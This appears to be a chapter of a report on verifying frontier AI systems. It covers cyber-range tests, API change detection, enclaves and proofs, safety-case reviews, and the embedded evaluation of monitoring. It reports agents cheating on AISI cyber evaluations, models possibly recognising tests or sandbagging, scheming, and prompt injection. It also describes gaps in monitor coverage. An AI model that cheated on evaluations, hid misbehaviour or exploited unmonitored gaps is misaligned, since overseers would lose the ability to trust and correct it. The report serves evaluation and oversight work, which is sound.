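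Capable agents can also spend longer on a single task than older ones. In December 2026 AISI reported on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time as 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. In three days, a tester with a single copy of the network could complete only one typical GPT-6 Astra run. Stopping every run after a day would have turned most of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures.

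Limits on how much computing an agent may use affect the published results of many tests. AISI has found that raising the limit changes an agent's measured ability and even how fast the whole field seems to be improving. When an agent fails a test, the result is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers disclose when they stopped it.

Successes also need checking, because the agent may have cheated. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It reviews the transcripts by hand before publishing results, and knows of no case that its reviewers missed. It acknowledges that these reviews provide limited assurance, and expects more capable models to try harder to hide cheating.

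Zero Energy also had an error, a faulty router setting that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. No security staff were watching the network, and the models' safeguards were off. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections, according to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. None of this undermines the central finding that the models can break into a well-defended network once they are inside its outer boundary. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% under the same conditions. The test did not address whether the public product's safeguards would stop a criminal from using it to break into such a network.

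### Who decides what is published

A developer that grants access can attach conditions to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and one clause requires them to submit any publication based on their work to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI defines confidential information to include its unreleased models and everything those models produce. Another excerpt allows researchers to publish non-commercial results they obtain from the public version.

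OpenAI says it reviews assessors' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy before publication, and it lists reports published after such a review. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but a reader who sees five favourable reports cannot know whether OpenAI declined to approve others. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. It lists its work with CAISI and AISI separately, so the two institutes may have different terms.

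Independent publication can add to what a system card discloses, as it did for Astra. The system card contains AISI's counts for Astra but none for earlier models on the same test. AISI published the comparison with Sol and GPT-5.5, the most unfavourable part of the finding, 25 days later. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, also published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed, some in widely used software, but that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

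### Developers testing each other

Competitors can also do this checking. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran security tests on each other's models, which The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* calls an unprecedented collaboration. A rival developer has skilled staff, plenty of computing power and private tests that the other company has not trained on. If it runs the same tests on its own models, the results are easier to compare than figures from two separate system cards.

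When two companies test each other's models, their commercial incentives can bias the results in either direction. Each company gains when its competitor looks unsafe, which gives it a reason to search hard and interpret ambiguous results harshly. But each also knows that the other is about to publish findings about its models, so both might prefer to be gentle. They also share an interest in keeping quiet about weaknesses common to the whole industry. A government institute lacks these commercial motives, but it depends on the developers' goodwill while access is voluntary.

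## Checking that the tested system is the one in use

A test result describes the version tested, and an assistant can change without notice. ChatGPT agent apparently changed in the middle of a test before its release in 2025. SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks, was putting questions to the agent when it began to answer after a single step, usually of about 15 seconds, instead of working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code. OpenAI reports in the system card that the agent scored lower than o3, an older model, on the questions asked while it was answering this way, so anyone who saw only those scores would have underestimated it.

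### What can change after a test

Every part of an assistant can change, including parts that its developer doesn't control. The table gives invented examples for a user who types "read my email and book the trip".

| Part | Possible change | Effect on the trip request |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider sends requests to a newer or cheaper model | Different mistakes, and different resistance to planted instructions |
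| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Someone deletes the line about asking before paying | The assistant buys the ticket without asking |
| Tool list | The developer adds a cloud storage connector | A planted email can now lead the assistant to private files |
| Permissions | The spending limit rises from $500 to $5,000 | A wrong booking can cost ten times as much |
| Filters | The developer loosens a filter that blocked too many harmless emails | More planted instructions reach the model |
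| Monitors | Staff stop reviewing some alerts | The developer notices a hijack later |
| Third-party servers | The travel company starts sharing passport data | Private data spreads although the developer changed nothing |

Assistants sometimes change after release. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's assistant on X. A developer can also lift a restriction on purpose. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory off but wrote that it might revisit that decision. The AI Agent Index has conflicting entries on memory, which suggest that OpenAI later switched it on. If it did, a successful prompt injection could reach data that it could not have reached when OpenAI ran its injection tests.

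### Version names and change logs

The easiest check is to record the version and date of every test and follow the provider's change log. This takes minutes and is sometimes enough. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI announced in its log that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Anyone who had tested an assistant built on the old model could see that the results no longer applied.

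A log contains only changes the provider knows about and chooses to announce. Chauvin and colleagues describe infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model. The bugs went undetected for weeks, so no log could have listed them during that time.

### Repeating a behavioural test

A tester who doesn't want to rely on announcements can rerun the same tasks. This tests the whole product, whichever part has changed, but it takes many trials when failures are rare.

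Suppose an assistant made the wrong booking in 1% of trials last spring, and a tester wants to know whether the rate has risen to 3%. By convention, the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, the number of trials needed for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

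The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 1% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 trials of each version. The tester would expect about 8 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one. With only 100 trials of each, the expected counts are 1 and 3, a difference that chance often produces. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the tester needs about 2,300 trials of each.

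At a dozen model calls per booking, 765 trials of each version take about 18,000 calls. The old version may be unavailable by the time anyone suspects a change, so the tester has to run the old version's trials in advance and keep the mailbox, websites and prompts unchanged. Frequent checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly comparisons at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

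A significant rise in the failure rate shows that this kind of failure has become more common on these tasks, but does not show which part of the assistant caused the change. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence. If the developer has added a cloud storage connector and none of the tasks involve stored files, the connector won't affect the rate, however dangerous it is.

### Comparing outputs statistically

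Comparing the text of ordinary answers takes far fewer queries than counting rare failures, because every answer gives some information about the model that wrote it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this kind for checking companies that host Meta's Llama models. Since Meta publishes the weights, a tester can run an authentic copy and compare its answers with those from a company's endpoint, the address where customers send requests.

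The tester sends both the same 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two sources is then

(average similarity within the authentic sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

If both sources serve the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources resemble each other about as much as answers from the same source, and the distance between the two groups of answers is close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the original ones.

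In simulations, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints from nine companies and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

A difference between two endpoints doesn't show that one is worse or more dangerous. On a coding test, the distance between endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A pass also doesn't prove that the model is the same. If a host replaced the large Llama 3.1 model with the small one, the test would detect it about 75% of the time. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5, also warns against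 treating a pass as a guarantee that a service delivers what it claims.

A dishonest host could recognise test queries and send only those to the genuine model, so Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the comparison in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid recognisable query patterns. A host could also send a fraction of its customers' requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write, and is designed to ignore shifts that affect every answer, such as a new default system prompt. Ignoring such shifts is sensible for catching fraud, but a new system prompt may be the change that matters most in a tool-using assistant.

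Outsiders have no authentic copy of closed models such as GPT or Claude, so they can only compare an endpoint with its own past behavior. Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to do this. They look for short prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first word, but one of these prompts might produce each of its two words half the time. After even a slight change to the model, it usually produces the same word every time. If such a prompt is sent three times to an unchanged model, it would produce the same first word all three times in a quarter of cases, but five such prompts would all do so only about one time in a thousand.

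The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, including the one that Together AI had announced. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, although most of the models were cheap. The method can't distinguish a harmless software update from a dangerous one, so it is best used to decide when to pay for the 765 trials. It also requires access to the first word the model produces, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

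### Signed records from secure hardware

Outsiders can get direct evidence of which program ran if the developer cooperates by running it in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code that changes if the code does. It then signs a record of the hash with a key that never leaves the hardware. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published code.

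*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to connect a test result to the model that customers later use. The auditor loads encrypted questions and test code into an enclave, and the developer loads the encrypted model, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that the model has the same fingerprint and returns a signed record with the answer.

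The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. They report a ratio of 21.7, which appears to leave out the extra cost of the enclave itself. They expect a version that uses secure graphics processors to cost as little as five times the normal price.

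Their design also lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. The record doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and compression is one of the changes Gao and colleagues built their test to detect.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied signed records to a tool-using assistant. They placed an open-source safety filter in an enclave, between the assistant and the outside world, so each signed record shows that the filter ran before the answer went out. This made responses about a third slower, and the enclave's computer cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the assistant. The team detected all the simulated tampering when verifying the records.

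A record that the filter ran doesn't show that it works. One filter caught only 54% of unsafe content in tests, and a dishonest developer can study the open-source code to find ways around it. The assistant also relied on GPT-5.1, which ran on outside servers. The record shows how the enclave's software called that model, but users have to trust the provider about which model answered. The same limit applies to any other tool that runs outside the enclave, such as a travel company's server.

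Trusting any signed record requires trusting the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Someone also has to keep an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints, because a valid signature on an old version with a known flaw offers little protection.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each output, the developer then proves that the committed model produces it from the given input. The proof turns the whole calculation into equations, and the developer must reply to random challenges about them. If any step were false, at least one reply would almost certainly be wrong. Checking the proof takes seconds or less.

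Producing a proof is far slower. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes just over 13 minutes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model of that size, but this assumes a separate proof for every new token. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once, and one proves up to 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, made in a blog post that was not peer reviewed. If that claim is correct, proving time will be much less of an obstacle.

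Some compromises take less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, on a model for which a full proof takes 388 seconds. The developer then reveals the values along a path through the network instead of proving every step. This proof is much larger than a full one, at about 3.4 megabytes, and it exposes some of the model's weights.

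Proofs can also cover evaluations. In one system that Xia and colleagues review, an auditor chooses the inputs and the developer proves that a committed model reaches the claimed score. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the covered parts of the calculation took 131 seconds per 512-token input. At that speed, proving all the model calls in 765 bookings would take about two weeks on one processor if each call were 512 tokens long, and a real assistant's calls are usually much longer.

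Such a proof establishes that the developer did not invent the score or switch models, but the auditor may still have chosen poor questions. It also covers less of the product than the booking test, because it certifies only the model's arithmetic and not the permissions, the monitors or what the tools did with the results. Even the arithmetic may differ slightly from what customers get, because the proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to whole or fixed-point numbers.

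### When a finding should lapse

Since no practical check covers every part of an assistant, evaluators should state the conditions under which a finding stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to the version, components, integrations, tools and uses that the evaluators examined.

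For the travel assistant, a finding might read: "In March, this version booked the wrong trip in 8 of 765 trials, with access to a mailbox, a browser and a card with a $500 limit, and with confirmation before every payment." The finding should lapse if the developer replaces the model, adds a tool, raises the limit or drops the confirmation. A serious incident or a new kind of attack should also prompt a new test, even if the assistant has not changed, because the old trials did not cover that incident or attack. The finding should also have a fixed expiry date, in case something changes without anyone noticing.

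These conditions can be too strict. OpenAI writes that it can rapidly update its filters when it learns of new attacks. If every update invalidated a finding, the company would have a reason to delay fixes. A short repeat test is reasonable after a filter update, while a new payment tool requires the full set of trials.

Outsiders can't see most of these changes, so the developer would have to report them. Brundage and colleagues think audits that could rule out serious deception are not yet feasible, so outsiders have to take those reports partly on trust. Monitoring like that of Chauvin and colleagues can catch some unreported changes to the model, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that third parties were doing little of it.

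## Reviewing the developer's written case for safety

Even when the tested version is the one in use, a reviewer has to check the developer's reasoning from the test results to its conclusion. Developers set out this reasoning in safety cases and risk reports. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risks from a developer's models and practices, and sections of it can be written as safety cases.

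### The parts of a safety case

The developer first specifies the model version, tools, permissions and users that the argument covers. The top claim states what will not happen within that scope. The developer divides it into sub-claims that, if all true, should guarantee the top claim. Evidence such as test results or design documents supports each sub-claim, and assumptions are statements the developer relies on without offering evidence. In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that would undermine a claim. In a finished case, the developer has either answered each defeater or recorded it as a remaining risk that someone has agreed to accept.

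Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic describes how a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, defines its terms and makes eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and a single overlooked path to harm could refute that claim. The section also includes a review by Claude, but this adds little independent scrutiny because Claude models are being assessed.

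Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims, each worded more weakly ("unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely"). The sub-claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models' alignment.

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a flaw. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is misaligned (odds of 1 to 4), then learns of two reassuring results, each four times as likely if the model is well aligned. If the results are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 16 and then to 1 to 64, and the suspicion drops to about 1.5%. If the second result merely repeats the first, the suspicion stays at about 6%. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow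 more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. That flaw could affect tests of both earlier and current models, so a reviewer should ask how far the sub-claims depend on the same kind of test.

### An illustrative case for an email assistant

The following example is an illustration with invented figures. A company wants to release an assistant that reads a customer's mailbox, sends and deletes messages, and opens web pages. The company's top claim is "hidden instructions will not cause data loss".

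A reviewer would start with the wording. "Data loss" could mean that messages disappear or that strangers obtain them, and no test can establish that it "will not" happen. The company therefore settles on a claim it can test: in any year, fewer than 2 in 1,000 customers will lose private messages, or have them reach a stranger, because the assistant obeyed instructions hidden in an email. The company assumes that each customer receives one such email a year.

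| Sub-claim | Company's evidence | Reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely obeys hidden instructions | It obeyed 10 of 1,000 | The company wrote all the attacks in advance. When attackers could revise theirs after each failure, the model obeyed 50 of 1,000 |
| Customers reject harmful actions when the assistant asks for confirmation | Volunteers rejected 90 of 100 | The volunteers knew they were in a security study. Customers doing ordinary work rejected 70 of 100 |
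| No data can leave or disappear without confirmation | The design document requires confirmation for sending and deleting | Opening a web page can also pass data to a stranger, and the assistant does that without asking |
| Customers leave confirmation switched on | None | One customer in five switches it off |

On the company's figures, a customer's yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which meets the target. On the reviewer's figures, the risk is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 with confirmation on and 0.05 with it off. The average is

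0.8 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.022,

or 22 in 1,000, which is 11 times the target. This figure leaves out the web pages, a path to harm that the company missed and nobody has measured. It also assumes that emails good at fooling the model are no better than others at fooling the customer, which may be wrong.

The company's results were accurate, but they came from conditions too easy to support the first two sub-claims. The sub-claim about confirmation settings was an assumption, and it was false. The company also never resolved its own objection that someone might send the same customer many such emails. If ten arrived in a year and each had an independent chance of success, the average risk would be about 19%.

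Suppose the company makes confirmation compulsory and stops the assistant from opening web pages while it has access to the mailbox. If the new block works, the remaining risk is 15 in 1,000 for one attack a year. The company cannot honestly keep its original claim at that level of risk. It can defend a higher limit in public, hold back the release, or reduce the risk further, for example by letting the assistant write only to people the customer has emailed before.

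### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. They then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If both claims are right, Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its aims were bad.

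*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning each worked about one day a week for three months, relying on published documents. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on their draft.

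The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of authors who want their own argument to succeed. They also made their own list of possible paths to harm so they could look for gaps in DeepMind's analysis. Their method, Assurance 2.0, is partly Bloomfield's work, so their favourable view of it is not independent evidence that it works well. But readers can check most of their objections against DeepMind's text.

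Several objections concern what the safety case covers. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument applied to the language model alone or also to its tools, memory and guardrails. DeepMind described the setting as "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

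They then looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike failure counts as severe under the reviewers' financial threshold. Both cases show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, and a scheming model might need only one such change. But both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model would succeed.

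DeepMind gave little evidence that stealth is important. It claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees, who have rarely managed to sabotage their companies. That comparison may not hold for an AI system, which can work faster than any employee and produce more than people can review.

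The tests supported narrower claims than the safety argument required. For both stealth and awareness, the reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind also did not prove that the model had not deliberately underperformed (sandbagged). It listed several defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, and called them important, but did not estimate the resulting risks or explain why it accepted them.

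The reviewers held the document to the standard they would expect for a decision to deploy a dangerous system, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or written it as research. If it was research, some of the missing engineering analysis is not a serious fault. Their objection about stealth matters either way, because it concerns whether the argument supports its conclusion. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

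They recommend that reviewers obtain the following from a developer:

- the purpose of the safety case and the decision it supports
- an exact definition of the harm it covers, and the reason for that threshold
- a description of the system, the people who will use it and the oversight they will work under
- the analysis of hazards, and of how much rigour the possible harm demands
- the period for which the case is valid
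- any unresolved defeaters, and the parts of the argument the developer considers weakest

If some evidence must stay confidential, they want the developer to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Much of this list would take the developer little effort to provide. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material that DeepMind might already have had. They write that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for what was missing.

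### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. It accepts no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

Three METR staff members reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication review, though Anthropic's feedback led to minor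 wording changes and an improvement in method.

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed the methodology, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Because METR worked only from Anthropic's report, its agreement adds little evidence that the test results were right.

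METR's statement that Anthropic redacted nothing is useful information about this review. But the public never sees what a company blocks, and reviewers who know about a veto may soften a criticism before anyone asks them to. The same applies to OpenAI's right to approve its assessors' publications. The four companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its text.

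METR had received more material for its earlier reviews. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic wrote the report, its first of this kind, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, other non-public material, written answers and interviews with staff. METR disputed part of the argument about misaligned reasoning but agreed that the risk was very low.

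In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but finds several sub-claims weak. METR mainly doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect a problem, since the model might have recognised them as tests. METR relied partly on people having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding to release.

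METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on AI that automates research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, citing a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also miscounted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up AI research before automating it completely.

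METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including METR's own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had not provided enough evidence to show it.

METR returned to the subject in November, with far greater access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redacted material mattered to the findings.

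### Checking the argument and checking the facts

A reviewer can show that an argument fails even if all its evidence is true. In the illustrative case, a reviewer who knew only the assistant's design could have spotted the danger from web pages. But the reviewer could not have found out by reading whether the company really tested 100 volunteers, or whether it ran the study five times and reported the best result.

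Anthropic's August report contains an example of a fact that outsiders could not have found by reading. The company uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors until April 2026, so the gap existed when Anthropic published its February report. Even a reviewer who thought to ask whether the classifiers covered all traffic would have needed records or a truthful answer from staff.

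Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap. It also disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored and without restrictions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers such disclosures valuable as long as the company has not silently omitted anything worse. A reviewer who has only the report cannot tell whether the company has done so.

Access to the underlying material helps reviewers catch errors like the survey miscount, which they can detect by comparing the summary with the survey answers. But the developer usually selects the material, and records can be incomplete. Document review is therefore much better for finding bad arguments than for confirming that an argument is sound.

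### Arguments for and against numbers

Anthropic's move from a "very low" to a "low" risk estimate shows why some readers want numbers. Readers cannot tell from the words alone whether the estimated risk doubled or grew tenfold, or how it compares with the risk society accepts from a power station or an aircraft.

Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Anthropic claims that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it. Suppose one reader takes these to mean 1% and 70%, and another takes them to mean 5% and 55%. The first gets a 0.3% chance (0.01 × 0.30) that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail, and the second gets 2.25% (0.05 × 0.45). The two readers could accept the whole argument and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than seven. Both estimates are upper limits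 on the risk of catastrophe, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic.

A doubt is also harder to leave unaddressed when the developer has put a number on it. If DeepMind had given even a rough range for each of its unresolved defeaters, reviewers could have asked where the ranges came from and whether the total was acceptable.

The main argument against scoring evidence numerically is that nobody knows the right inputs. Barrett and colleagues compared how likely each test result would be if a claim were true and if it were false. They decided not to publish numerical scores because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Most of the disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right ability, and a score would have hidden that. The two reviewers who made these comparisons found them a useful discipline but did not use the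 results directly.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are very hard to test against experience. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and 99.95% if it is 1 in 10,000, so five such years provide almost no evidence about which estimate is right.

Very small estimates have a further problem, because the argument behind them may be wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the argument is sound, *r* the risk if it is sound, and *s* the risk if it is not. The overall risk is

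*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *s*.

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, and a reader is 95% sure that the developer's argument is sound but thinks the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were flawed. The overall risk is then about 1 in 20,000, some 50 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Further tests that lower the developer's figure would hardly change the total, so the developer would do better to have outsiders look for flaws in the argument.

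Numbers are most useful for product risk, where companies can check them against experience. For severe risk, a developer should give a range, show the inputs and identify the ones that rest on judgement. A reviewer can then change inputs and see whether the conclusion still holds. In the email case, replacing two test results raised the estimated risk above the target.

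## Evaluators with access to the developer's staff, records and internal systems

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to the developer's staff, documents and internal systems, usually on its premises. They can look for places where the company's practice differs from a convincing safety case, as with the contractor traffic that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters missed.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluators' access as comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. They point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing. European Central Bank inspectors, for instance, get a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to the relevant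 systems.

Most embedded evaluations so far have examined the agents that developers use themselves. They write code, run experiments, and help to train and monitor other models. These agents use the same tool loop as an assistant that books trips, but their tools give them access to the company's own code and computers.

### Claims that only insiders can check

A developer may claim that it monitors its internal agents and stops dangerous behaviour quickly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) breaks such a claim into parts. Monitors have to run everywhere that agents work, detect an agent that has gone out of control, and be trustworthy themselves, since developers often build them from their own models. Someone then has to act on the alerts.

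Shortfalls in these parts multiply. If monitors cover a share *c* of agent activity, detect a share *d* of the harmful actions they cover, and staff respond in time to a share *r* of the resulting alerts, the company stops a share

*c* × *d* × *r*

of harmful actions. With invented figures of 80%, 95% and 90%, that is 68%. An outsider who received a copy of the monitor and some test records would measure only the 95%. Even the 68% is too high if agents misbehave more often in the places that nobody monitors.

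| Question | How an embedded evaluator could check |
|---|---|
| Do monitors cover all agent activity? | Compare the places where agents run with the monitors' records, and run harmless test actions in each place to see whether they appear |
| Who answers the alerts? | Trigger test alerts without warning, trace past alerts to the people who closed them, and ask those people what they did |
| What are agents allowed to do? | List the accounts and permissions an agent holds, and try a harmless action that the rules forbid |

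A developer could build a copy of its systems for testers to examine from outside, but the testers would have to trust that the copy was accurate and up to date. Charnock and colleagues give an example of a flaw that outsiders would probably have missed. An evaluator from METR, working at Anthropic, found a weakness in how the company's software labelled agent traffic, which could leave some of it largely unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

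### The case against testing only the final version

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this arrangement misses several kinds of risk. Developers use models internally long before release, so a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor before any outsider has seen it. Many risks also depend on the monitors and procedures around a model, which testers cannot examine if they receive only the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in the test than in ordinary use.

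The gap between internal use and release can matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October 2026. Staff were already using the most capable of the company's internal models in their work.

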